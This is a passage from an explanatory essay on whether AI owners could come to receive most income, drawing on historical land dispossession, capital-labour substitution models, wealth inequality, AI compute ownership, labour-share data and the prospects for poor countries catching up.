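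The Choctaw did so two years later. Many of them had spent less time farming so they could hunt deer for the European leather trade, and had bought guns, cloth and tools on credit. The price of deerskins fell, the deer became scarce, and the debts grew. In the Treaty of Mount Dexter of 1805, the Choctaw gave up about 4.1 million acres in what are now Mississippi and Alabama. The United States paid $50,500, a little over 1 cent an acre, and promised another $3,000 a year. Of the $50,500, $48,000 went towards the Choctaw's debts to merchants.

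Each purchase on credit may have been voluntary and even sensible, but individuals ran up debts that were paid with land belonging to the whole nation. Dependence on trade also made it harder for the Choctaw to refuse to sell land, since they could no longer easily do without the goods. In Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo's model, a group that depends more on the settlers' economy is more likely to sell and less likely to go to war.

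### Division into individual plots

By the 1880s Native nations had lost most of their territory, and the government sought the land inside their reservations. The Dawes Act of 1887 allowed the government to divide land that a tribe held in common into private farms. The head of a family received 160 acres, a single adult 80 and a child 40. The government could then buy the remaining land, which it called surplus, and open it to settlers.

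The size of the plots largely determined the size of the surplus. Suppose a reservation of 1 million acres had 1,000 families, each with two parents and three children. Each family would receive 160 acres plus 40 for each child, or 280 acres. Together they would get 280,000 acres, and the other 720,000 would be surplus, even if the tribe had used them for grazing or hunting.

The act stopped owners from selling their plots for 25 years. In 1906 Congress let officials lift the restriction early for people they judged competent to manage their own affairs, and officials sometimes did this without the owner's consent. The owner then had to pay property tax, often with little cash income, and could mortgage or sell the plot. Many lost their land to tax collectors, lenders or buyers who paid too little.

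Native Americans held about 138 million acres in 1887 and about 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the allotment policy. Of the 90 million acres lost, about 60 million went as surplus or in related cessions, and about 27 million had been individually owned plots. An Independent Institute review of Anderson's book describes the resulting reservations as checkerboards, with non-Native owners holding much of the land between Native plots. The review also criticises Anderson's explanation of poverty on reservations for paying too little attention to land taken without compensation, compared with badly designed institutions.

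Many of the law's supporters believed that private farms would make Native Americans prosperous and protect them from further seizures. They also wanted to break up the tribes and absorb their members as ordinary American citizens. Allotment ended up displacing Native Americans on a very large scale.

Settlement then made the losses harder to reverse. Homesteaders could claim a plot of public land by living on it and farming it. Allen and Leonard (2024), in *Late Homesteading*, find that land was much more likely to go to homesteaders if the government had taken it from Native nations. They argue that settling the land helped secure the government's title to it.

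### New Zealand's Native Land Court

New Zealand, by contrast, introduced competition between buyers, but Māori still lost land. The 1840 Treaty of Waitangi gave the British Crown the exclusive right to buy Māori land. The Native Lands Acts of 1862 and 1865 ended that right, let settlers buy directly, and set up a court to convert customary ownership into titles that the owners could sell.

By custom, kin groups owned the land, and many people within each group held overlapping rights to gardens, fisheries and forests. Under the 1865 act, the court usually put no more than ten names on a title. Chiefs often thought of themselves as trustees for everyone else, but the law treated the people named as outright owners, who could sell without asking the rest.

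The process also created debt. A single claimant could bring a block before the court, and everyone else with a claim had to attend or risk losing their claim. Hearings could last for weeks in a distant town. Families bought food and lodging on credit, paid for surveys and lawyers, and then sold land to settle the bills. In 1870 Henry Sewell, the minister of justice, said one aim of the law was the "detribalisation" of Māori.

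Māori held about 80% of the North Island in 1860, about 40% in 1890 and roughly a quarter in 1910. Some of this loss came from other causes, especially the government's confiscation of more than a million hectares during and after the wars of the 1860s.

Ending the monopoly on buying land did not help Māori much, because having a single buyer had not been the sellers' main problem. Competition may well have raised the price of some blocks, but it could not protect a community that had lost the power to refuse as a group, and whose members each had reason to sell before somebody else did.

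### What Native nations were left with

*Effects of Land Dispossession and Forced Migration on Indigenous Peoples in North America* (Farrell et al., 2021) measured the combined effect of these methods. It used treaties, maps, tribal records and other archives to compare the areas where several hundred tribes once lived with the land those tribes have today in the United States.

The tribes have lost 98.9% of their land if land used by several tribes is counted once for each tribe, or 93.9% if it is counted only once. About 42% of the tribes in the historical records now have no federally or state-recognised land. For the rest, present land averages 2.6% of the size of their historical land and lies an average of 239 kilometres away from it, so many tribes also lost places they knew well.

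Present-day tribal lands have more days of extreme heat and less rain on average than the tribes' historical lands. They are also less likely to lie above valuable oil and gas. The results for farming are mixed, with no clear overall decline in the land's suitability for crops. The difference in oil and gas means that most tribes missed a later rise in the value of land they had once held. It does not show that officials deliberately picked barren land, because officials in the 1830s could not have known where oil companies would later drill.

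These figures depend on incomplete records. Early documents are scarce, Europeans wrote most of them, and they often show changing and overlapping territories as a single line on a map. Better records might change the exact percentages, but the loss is so large that better records could hardly change the overall conclusion.

### Enclosure in England

Land also moved from weaker to stronger groups within a single society. In much of England, a villager might farm several narrow strips scattered across large open fields, graze a cow on the common and gather fuel there. Enclosure replaced these arrangements with separate, fenced farms. Parliament passed around 4,000 enclosure acts, mostly between 1750 and 1830, covering about a fifth of England.

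Landowners started an enclosure by petitioning Parliament, which generally wanted the support of the owners of about three-quarters of the land by value. A few large owners could therefore outweigh everyone else in the village. Commissioners then divided the fields and the common among people with legal claims. Cottagers who used the common only by custom usually got nothing. Small owners received a plot but had to pay their share of the surveys, legal fees and hedges, and many sold to a larger neighbour.

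*The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2022) finds that by 1830 enclosure had raised crop yields by about 45% and made landownership more unequal. Simply comparing enclosed parishes with others would be misleading, because landowners may have enclosed the parishes that had the most to gain. The economists therefore use a feature of parliamentary procedure that affected which parishes got an enclosure act but had no direct connection with the quality of their farming.

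Other historians have estimated a much smaller gain in output. In *Enclosure and the Yeoman* (1992), Robert Allen argued that farmers in open fields had already achieved most of the rise in English yields, and that enclosure mainly moved income from farmers to landlords. The two accounts differ on how much the country gained, but in both, large landowners did well.

If the higher estimate is right, the larger harvest could in principle have paid for full compensation to the cottagers with some left over, but the law did not require full compensation. The comparison is useful for the displacement argument because the cottagers shared a language, religion and government with the people who enclosed the commons. They had almost no say in that government, though, because few of them could vote and the Parliament that judged the petitions was full of landowners.

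### Did Britain need land overseas?

In *The Great Divergence* (2000), the historian Kenneth Pomeranz argues that land overseas helped Britain to industrialise. He finds that England and the Yangzi delta, the richest part of China, were at a similar level of development until well into the 18th century. Both were running short of land for food, fibre, fuel and timber. Britain escaped the shortage, he argues, because it had accessible coal and could draw on the Americas.

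Pomeranz estimates that Britain would have needed more than 23 million acres of pasture to replace its American cotton with wool in 1830, more than all its existing cropland and pasture combined. He estimates that growing enough food to replace the calories in imported sugar would have taken roughly another 2 million acres. Historians call such areas "ghost acres".

The Yangzi delta also imported food, timber and raw cotton, mostly from the Chinese interior. As the interior's population grew, people there ate more of their own rice and spun more of their own cotton, so they had less to sell. In the Americas, epidemics and conquest had made land abundant, and planters forced enslaved Africans to grow crops for export. Plantations also bought cloth, tools and sometimes food from outside. They could therefore keep supplying Britain on a larger scale than the Chinese interior could supply the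 delta.

The main criticism is that Britain could have bought these goods elsewhere, or used less of them. The ghost-acre calculation assumes that people would have wanted just as much cloth even if it had to be made from British wool at a much higher price. In *Made in America?* (2008), the economic historians Gregory Clark, Kevin O'Rourke and Alan Taylor test Pomeranz's claim with a model of trade between Britain and the rest of the world in 1760 and 1850. They find that foreign trade was vital to Britain's industrial growth, but that trade with the Americas was not. In their model, Britain without American cotton buys from other regions and loses only a little income.

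## How could AI owners come to receive most income, and how far has this gone?

The settlers, land companies and English landlords who took over other people's land already had money, soldiers or a parliament behind them. AI owners would need to gain comparable power, and according to the displacement argument they would get it through their incomes. Workers still receive more than half of what the economy produces after two centuries of automation, because more machines have usually made workers more valuable.

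### Why more capital has usually raised wages

On the farm with ten tractors and five drivers, the wage bill rose and the owner's income fell because farmers were all bidding for the same drivers. A single owner may still gain by buying another machine, but when all owners do so, they lower the return on every machine.

The strength of this effect depends on how easily firms can replace labour with capital, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) imagines that wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment. If firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. If they use only 5% more, it is 0.5. Capital and labour are gross complements when the elasticity is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1.

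Economists often write this relationship as a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, a is the weight on capital and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If each input earns what one more unit of it adds to output, then:

Capital share = aK^ρ / [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]

Suppose the weight on capital is 0.3 and labour stays at 1 while capital grows from 1 to 100. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, ρ is −1 and K^ρ falls from 1 to 0.01, so the capital share drops from 30% to 0.003/0.703, or about 0.4%. If the elasticity is 2, ρ is 0.5 and K^ρ rises from 1 to 10, so the capital share rises to 3/3.7, or about 81%. If the elasticity is 1, the share stays at 30%.

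| | Output | Capital share | Total wages | Owners' total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with capital at 1 | 1.0 | 30% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Capital at 100, elasticity 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.4% | 1.42 | 0.006 |
| Capital at 100, elasticity 1 | 4.0 | 30% | 2.79 | 1.19 |
| Capital at 100, elasticity 2 | 13.7 | 81% | 2.59 | 11.10 |

When the owners' capital grows a hundredfold and the elasticity is 0.5, their income falls by 98% and wages double. With an elasticity of 2, their income grows 37-fold and wages nearly quadruple. Wages rise in every case because the example only adds more machines of the same kind. They might not rise if new machines could do jobs that only people can do now.

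Capital's share of income grows if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1 and capital keeps growing faster than labour. Those who expect AI owners to receive most income think AI will push this elasticity from below 1 to above it.

### Why inequality could keep growing

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that without strong redistribution, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a war or a wasteful heir interrupts it. The rich save more of their income than the poor and earn higher returns on their savings. Trammell and Patel think his argument will probably hold in the future, although they think he was wrong about the past.

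They object to his theory's account of the past because it needs an elasticity above 1, and most of the evidence puts it lower. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found this result very robust, at least for the United States. Among countries with equally advanced technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have also worked mainly on saving labour, which makes sense if businesses were short of labour. If machines had already been able to replace workers freely, each improvement in technology could have permanently raised the growth rate, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries.

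Piketty's evidence comes from Britain and France in the middle of the 20th century, when capital was scarce relative to output and its share of income was low. With an elasticity below 1, that scarcity should have raised capital's share. Trammell and Patel reply that both governments regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who left out housing, adjusted for depreciation and price changes, and found that the amount of capital and its share of income moved in opposite directions, as they would with an elasticity below 1.

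All these estimates are for machines that need people to build, run or repair them. They are good evidence against Piketty's account of the past, but not enough to determine what would happen under full automation.

If nearly all income came from capital, incomes would become about as unequal as wealth. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the US Gini at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. They originally used 0.83 for wealth, from a report by the bank UBS that is no longer online. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

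Even a forecast of 0.75 for income may be too low, because poorer people tend to own things that AI would not make more productive. Real estate, mostly people's own homes, makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. An ordinary house near Kansas City would not help build robots or run a data centre, and little of its price is for the land. The price of a typical US house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

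Company shares are more likely to gain from automation, and the Gini coefficient for their ownership is probably well over 0.9. The wealthiest 1% of American households own 54% of the publicly traded shares held by households, while the poorest half own 1%. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares. For comparison, the highest income Gini ever recorded for a country is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014.

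Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep growing because people save different shares of their income and earn different returns. If everyone saved the same share, earned the same return, faced the same taxes and avoided sudden losses, inequality would level off, though at a very high level. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes and earn 10% a year. One reinvests 80% of its income and the other 40%, so their fortunes grow at 8% and 4%. The first family is nearly seven times as rich as the second after 50 years and about 44 times as rich after a century. In today's economy, the gap would be limited because the second family's children could get jobs and returns would fall as savers accumulated capital. Full automation would weaken both of these limits on inequality.

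Larger investors also tend to earn higher returns. Piketty found this pattern among American university endowments between 1980 and 2010, and attributed it to better managers and a wider choice of investments. Some of the fastest-growing companies are private, so small investors usually cannot buy their shares. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel link the rise to the growing value of proprietary technology, which outsiders find hard to assess and companies may not want to reveal. They add that AI could reverse the trend by making private companies easier to value or by helping small savers pool their money.

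Inheritance would matter much more in such an economy. Young people now save from their wages, and a few start companies that make them richer than the heirs to old fortunes. If AI systems did the work and started the companies, a child's wealth would depend almost entirely on how much their parents passed on. Rich families already use trusts to stop heirs from spending their inheritance quickly. Foundations could also grow very large, since US law requires them to spend only 5% of their assets each year and they might earn far more than that.

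The essay's forecasts about inheritance are its most speculative part, because they need family fortunes to survive for generations without a revolution, a confiscatory tax or a run of bad investments. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that extreme inequality follows from the essay's premises but finds several of them implausible. He doubts, for example, that people would still own most capital, or that anyone would respect property claims of unlimited size. But AI owners could come to receive most income long before any of this is tested, because that requires only a large shift from wages to profits.

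### How high could the capital share go?

Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income, but thinks Trammell and Patel move too quickly from a rising share to one of nearly 100%. In his view, the share could climb to 60% or 70% and stay there for a long time, with workers still earning a substantial part of income. He faults their essay for skipping this middle scenario.

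Albrecht argues that investors want a return that covers a machine's loss of value plus a reward for waiting, which he puts at 3% to 5% a year. When another machine would return less than that total, the stock of capital stops growing. The capital share can therefore approach 100% only if labour becomes worthless or if the return stays above that total however many machines there are.

In the example with an elasticity of 2, the return on another unit of capital starts at 30% and falls towards 9%, but never reaches it. If savers want 3% for waiting and machines lose 5% of their value each year, the hurdle is 8%. The return always exceeds that, so capital grows without limit and its share of income approaches 100%. If machines lose 10% a year instead, the hurdle is 13%, and capital stops growing at about 28 times its starting level, when its share is 69%.

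Fast progress in AI could greatly raise the return that new machines must earn, because even a working chip loses value when a better one comes out. Albrecht considers a 30% annual loss plausible for the most advanced hardware. If investors also need 3% a year for waiting, each new machine would have to return 33% a year, for ever.

That is high for an ordinary business but perhaps not for an automated one. *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Trammell, 2026) describes machines that build more machines without human help, with a return that does not fall as they multiply. If a group of robots could build its own equivalent in a year, the return would be 100%, three times Albrecht's hurdle. If that took five years, the return would be about 20%, too low to clear the hurdle. Obsolescence also benefits investors, because the better chip that makes an old one less valuable gives them more computing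 power for the same money. Albrecht acknowledges that robots building robots could make investment cheaper, and says he does not know how easily machines will replace labour or how fast they will depreciate.

Shortages of land, energy or minerals would eventually limit the number of even self-copying machines. But the income would then go to whoever owned the scarce resource, so a limit on capital's growth would not necessarily protect workers' share of income.

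Albrecht's middle scenario is enough for the displacement argument, because a capital share of 70% would already give most income to owners of capital. But these owners would include landlords, pension savers and supermarket shareholders as well as AI owners. AI owners would receive most income only if AI systems and their hardware earned most of the return on capital, or if AI owners bought much of the other capital.

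### Would people still pay for human work?

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology writer Ben Thompson expects people to keep inventing new work, as they did when they left farming. In 1810, 81% of the US population worked in agriculture, and two centuries later 1% did. Food became cheap and plentiful, while people moved into factory and office jobs that paid far more and that nobody in 1810 could have predicted. Thompson gives his own job as a podcaster as an example of new work.

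Farm machinery replaced farm workers, but people still had to design it, mine the metal for it, assemble it and sell it. Trammell said in a June 2026 interview with Patel that nobody has yet automated every stage of producing anything. Even for American computers and electronic products, only about half of the income across the supply chain goes to capital. Under full automation, machines would do the work at every stage, and probably most of the new jobs too, so the farming precedent would no longer apply.

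Thompson also argues that people will want some things, including art, company and romance, precisely because a person provides them. If so, even perfect robots could not replace the musicians at a concert, because the audience is paying partly to hear humans play.

Trammell concedes that a mild preference of this kind could keep the labour share high. He gives an example in which a person's satisfaction is

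u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services only one. But people value an additional unit of anything less when they already have plenty of it, and prices follow the value of the additional unit. Suppose everyone has one unit of human services. With one unit of machine-made goods per person, 9% of spending goes to human services. With five units, 52% does, and with ten units, 99%. Machine-made goods become so cheap that people spend almost nothing on them.

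Trammell still expects the labour share to fall, mainly because machines would make new products as well as more of the old ones. Cars and smartphones were unimaginable in Mongolia around the year 1000, so an economist there might have reasoned that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would then spend all their money on singers. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from more than half of US soda sales in 1940 to less than a fifth now. It kept its loyal customers, but competitors kept bringing out new drinks. AI could speed this up by inventing new products too.

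Services performed by humans also take up the customer's time. A person who can choose among astonishing machine-made entertainments may not want to spend an evening at an ordinary concert, even a free one. People would also keep spending on machine-made or scarce things they never have enough of, such as longer lives, military strength or a private beach.

The richest people's tastes could matter most. Someone who cares more about owning a growing company than about concerts will reinvest more and so end up with a larger share of all wealth and spending. Patel gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who pays for martial arts instructors and dancers but keeps most of his fortune in Meta, the company he controls, which spends heavily on data centres.

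Some experimental evidence supports Thompson's view. In the interview, Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, described an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. They offered much more when they thought a person had made it and it was the only copy. The human-made print lost much of its value when the researchers said there were 500 copies, while the price of the AI-made one did not change. Imas thinks people value the connection with an individual artist. He expects similar preferences to matter in some ordinary jobs, such as when a doctor explains a diagnosis, but says economists do not have the data to know how many jobs this applies to.

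Services provided by humans would have to grow enormously to keep the labour share high. Trammell calculates that arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1% of US GDP, and that pay for workers in those industries is less than 0.6% of GDP. Care, teaching and hospitality would add much more if people continued to insist on human staff. Even a high labour share might not help many people if most of the money went to a few famous performers. Trammell's central prediction is a very low labour share, but he accepts that it could stay high.

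### Who owns AI now?

A few companies own most of the world's AI hardware. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google is the largest owner, with around 25% of the capacity sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*.

The companies that build the best models often rent their computers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers were using in December 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The margins of error are wide, and Google DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

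| Developer | Capacity in use | Main owners of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation, employees and other investors |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | Alphabet, Google's parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | Founders, employees and investors, including Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | SpaceX |

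When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it announced that Microsoft held about 27% of the company, OpenAI's non-profit foundation about 26%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. Microsoft also rents computers to OpenAI, as Amazon and Google do to Anthropic. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic too, so all three companies can profit from the success of AI developers through both rental income and shareholdings.

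Anyone with savings can buy shares in Microsoft, Amazon or Alphabet, and millions of Americans own some through pension funds. In this sense AI already has many owners, but most of them own very little. If ownership of these companies is distributed like that of other listed shares, the 1% of households that hold 54% of listed shares would receive about 54% of any gains American households made on them.

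The hardware figures need some care because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* page counts a chip as belonging to the company that runs it, even if outside investors own part of the data centre or a lender holds the chip as collateral. Companies also use much of their capacity for advertising, search and other customers' work, and Epoch AI thinks most of the total probably does not go to the leading AI developers.

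Ownership is just as uneven between countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page estimates that 72% of the AI computing capacity installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself, which leaves less than a fifth for all other countries combined. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by then, about a third of the country's capacity. Other countries whose citizens own few American shares have little claim on the profits.

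AI owners are adding hardware quickly. In mid-2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace expected the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion that year on computing clusters, or about 2% of US GDP. Worldwide, it expected companies and governments to invest almost $1 trillion in data centres.

This spending is a cost to AI owners, and they will lose money on it if customers do not pay enough for AI. The price of computing power is an early sign of whether customers will. For decades computing became cheaper faster than people found new uses for it. Patel mentions the economist Chad Jones's finding that computing's share of the economy fell even as the number of transistors multiplied. But in June 2026, Patel said, renting an H100 chip cost more than it had three years earlier, despite better chips and far more capacity. This is what one would expect if the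 elasticity were above 1, since machines would then hold their value as they multiply. A temporary shortage could also explain the high price, since demand can grow faster than companies can build data centres.

### Is AI lowering the labour share?

Workers received 53.0% of output in the US nonfarm business sector in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is the lowest labour share since the series began in 1947. The figure is preliminary. The sector accounts for about three-quarters of GDP and excludes farms, government, non-profits and households.

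Over the year, output per hour grew by 2.1% and real hourly compensation by 1.0%, so workers earned slightly more but received a smaller share of the total. This is a mild version of what happened on the farm where wages tripled while the workers' share collapsed.

It is hard to say how much AI contributed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics originally put the labour share at 53.8% for the last quarter of 2025, already a record low, and then at 53.7% for early 2026. It has since revised its data back to 2021, so the drop to 53.0% may partly reflect the revision. The decline also began well before companies could buy useful AI systems. The economist Joachim Hubmer, whose work Trammell discusses, attributes the fall of recent decades to technology that created more uses for capital. Such technology includes much more than AI.

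Some economists doubt that the long decline happened. Imas pointed out in the interview with Patel that statisticians have changed their accounting methods several times in the last 30 or 40 years, and cited a paper that found no decline when the methods are kept the same.

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the effect should be visible in employment data. Imas said in June that any effect was barely visible in data from Yale University's Budget Lab, even for the most exposed occupations, such as software engineering. Hiring of junior programmers was somewhat below its earlier trend, while demand for senior ones had increased. Total hours worked in nonfarm businesses were 0.2% higher in the third quarter than a year before. Productivity has grown 2.2% a year since late 2019, which is faster than in the 2010s but equal to the average since 1947.

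AI could also lower the labour share without replacing any workers. The AI construction boom brings large profits to companies that sell chips and rent out computers, and these profits count as capital income. A fall caused by these profits could reverse if the boom ended, but national figures do not separate it from a fall caused by the use of AI.

The growth in AI computing capacity, its concentration in a few companies and the investment behind it are clearly due to AI, but most of the concentration of wealth is older. In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, Krugman (2026) argues that when AI arrived, American wealth was already far more concentrated than in the Gilded Age of the late 19th century. He blames low taxes on the rich, weak antitrust enforcement and cuts to social programmes since the 1980s. The shift towards private companies also started long before the AI boom. Because of these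 two trends, any large gains from AI would go first to a small group of people, unless governments changed the rules.

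## Could one country or company outgrow the rest of the world?

A government can tax AI owners who live within its borders, but a country that owns little AI has no claim on the profits of a country that owns a lot. The Industrial Revolution opened a similar gap between countries, and much of the world has still not closed it. Britain's income per head was about five times Mali's in 1800, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026). It is now about 25 times Mali's, even though industrial technology eventually reached Mali too.

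### Divergence and catch-up

Britain industrialised first, and its share of world output rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. But many Britons waited decades to benefit. Korinek and Stiglitz point out in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021) that some people in mid-19th-century cities lived much worse than they had in the countryside.

Countries that industrialised later could grow by buying machines and copying methods that already existed, which economists call catch-up growth. Japan, South Korea and China all grew this way, each faster than the one before, as The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* notes. Later starters had more to copy, more foreign capital to draw on and richer customers to sell to.

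They began with cheap labour. Factories made simple goods for export, and the exports brought in jobs, tax revenue and foreign currency. Firms learned from the work and moved on to more complicated products. Korinek and Stiglitz recall that half a century ago advisers told South Korea that its comparative advantage was in growing rice. The South Korean government rejected the advice because no country had become rich that way.

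The world's poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest for about 75 years, according to Trammell and Patel. Some poor countries have still failed to catch up for long periods. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) cites World Bank figures for 2016 to 2024, when income per head grew by 5.3% a year in China and 1.9% in the United States but shrank by 0.3% a year in sub-Saharan Africa.

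### Why full automation could weaken catch-up

Catch-up growth depends on workers who could produce much more with better equipment. Suppose a tailor in a poor country sews by hand, while a tailor in a rich country already has two sewing machines. A third machine in the rich country would add little, but a first one in the poor country might multiply the tailor's output. Investors therefore have a reason to send machines to poor countries, and wages there rise.

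A machine that sews without a tailor earns about as much in a poor country as in a rich one, so poor countries would lose this reason for catching up. Trammell and Patel, drawing on Korinek and Stiglitz, conclude that countries' incomes per head would then stay roughly proportional to the capital per head they started with. If one country has $200,000 of capital per person, another has $10,000, and both reinvest at the same rate, the first will still be 20 times as rich after both have grown tenfold. Trammell and Patel expect some exceptions among countries with the natural resources that an automated economy needs most.

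Korinek and Stiglitz think poorer countries' catch-up with richer ones could weaken well before full automation. If a new machine reduces employers' demand for labour at the existing wage, wages fall. Companies may also bring production back from countries with cheap labour to automated factories at home.

Some countries could become poorer in absolute terms. Korinek and Stiglitz imagine a crowded country that exports manufactured goods and uses the money to import food. If machines elsewhere start making the same goods more cheaply, its export prices fall, and wages could drop below what workers need to feed themselves. Within one country, a government could tax those who gained from the machines and compensate those who lost, but no world government exists to do the same between countries.

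They do not expect every developing country to lose. China no longer relies on cheap labour and may be among the winners. Other countries could adapt AI to farming and services, or steer it towards uses that employ more people.

Korinek and Stiglitz also predicted that AI would widen the gap in knowledge, because private companies would hold most of the expertise and data. This part of their argument looks weaker now that developers publish models only a few months behind the best.

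### What would a ten-year delay cost?

Latham-Proença, who wrote the Coefficient Giving essay and the technical note behind it, estimates what poor countries would lose if automation reached them late. He makes grants to speed up catch-up growth at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder.

His model treats the economy as a long list of tasks, each done by people or by machines. In its simplest form, output is

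Y = (K/f)^f × (L/(1 − f))^(1 − f),

where K is capital, L is labour and f is the share of tasks that machines do. While people still do some of the necessary tasks, extra machines bring diminishing returns. As f approaches 1, this bottleneck disappears and growth speeds up.

In the central scenario, growth in the leading economies rises from 2% a year to 18% over 15 years. The 18% comes from an earlier model of full automation by Korinek and Donghyun Suh. Poor countries follow the same path ten years later.

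Coefficient Giving lists several reasons to expect a delay. AI will probably automate office work first, and rich countries do more of it. Robots are expensive, and poor countries pay higher interest rates. They also have less reliable electricity and fewer factories where a new robot would fit.

Low wages delay automation too. A robot that costs $50,000 a year to own and run saves money if it replaces a worker in Seattle who costs $65,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, the worker might cost $2,000, so the same robot wouldn't save money until its annual cost fell below that.

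In the model, the length of the delay depends on how quickly machines become cheaper:

delay = time for machine costs to halve × log₂(cost disadvantage).

The cost disadvantage is how many times higher the cost of a machine, relative to the cost of a worker, is in the poor country than in the rich one. If it is ten times higher and machine costs halve every three years, the delay is about ten years, because a tenfold fall in cost takes about 3.3 halvings.

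A delay of a given length reduces income more when growth speeds up more. Once growth has reached its full rate both with and without the delay, income without the delay is e^(BD) times income with it, where B is the increase in the growth rate and D is the delay in years. If B is 0.16 and D is 10, income is about five times as high without the delay. The difference is smaller if machines take over only some of the tasks that people still do.

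| Share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over | Growth rate reached | Income without a ten-year delay, relative to income with it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18% | 5.0 times |
| 75% | 12.1% | 2.7 times |
| 50% | 7.7% | 1.8 times |

Coefficient Giving estimates that 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China would lose income worth $1.2 quadrillion in present value over 25 years. Each year cut from the delay would be worth about $42.6 trillion, more than a third of annual world output.

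These figures compare the same poor countries with and without the delay. Under the model's central settings, their average income would rise from $4,200 to about $22,000 after 25 years with the delay, compared with about $108,000 without it. In the model, people in these countries therefore fall far behind others while their own living standards rise.

Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, thinks a fixed delay is too optimistic. He argues that much of the world has still not fully adopted electricity, and that the few countries that caught up did so through low-wage work that AI might automate. Latham-Proença agrees that some countries may never reach the same level of automation. He also accepts that most mainstream economists expect AI to add only tenths of a percentage point to growth, which would make the scenario a thought experiment.

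### Which countries lead in AI?

In January 2026, the Council of Economic Advisers ranked the United States first on most measures, followed by China and then the European Union. American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, and Chinese companies attracted $9 billion. Between 2013 and 2024, private AI investment totaled more than $470 billion in the United States and about $50 billion in the EU.

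Private investment figures exaggerate the American lead over China, where the state plays a larger part. The Council cites an estimate that China's public sector would spend $56 billion on AI in 2025. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are also using state money to build data centres.

The United States also had most of the world's AI computing capacity, and Chinese developers trained almost all their models on American hardware. The gap in model quality was much smaller. The Council quotes a Microsoft report from November 2025 that found seven countries had a model among the world's best 200. Israel was last of the seven, and its best model was only 11 months behind the American frontier.

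The Council works for the president, and its paper promotes his policies, but most of these figures come from outside researchers. Its forecasts are less certain than its comparisons. The paper lists estimates that AI will raise output by anything from about 1% to 45%, mostly over ten years. Alonso and colleagues expect the United States to gain most, and poorer countries to fall further behind, if AI mainly replaces unskilled workers.

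### How a lead could keep growing

None of these figures shows that a leading country would keep pulling away. If two countries both grow at 3% a year, one that starts eight times as large stays eight times as large. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) describes how AGI and robots could change this. An economy could use its output to build more workers, which would produce more output to pay for still more workers.

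The result could be superexponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising. Davidson illustrates it with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years and k determines how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. At any moment, the growth rate is k times current output, so a larger economy grows faster.

Suppose k is 0.01, the leader starts with an output of 2 and the follower starts with 1.

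| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's output | Follower's growth rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2% | 1 | 1% | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 4% | 1.33 | 1.3% | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 10% | 1.67 | 1.7% | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 100% | 1.96 | 2% | 51 |

The leader starts with two-thirds of the combined output and has 98% by year 49. In year 50 the equation gives the leader infinite output, which is impossible, so the equation can apply only until some limit slows growth. The size of the lead depends on how long that takes.

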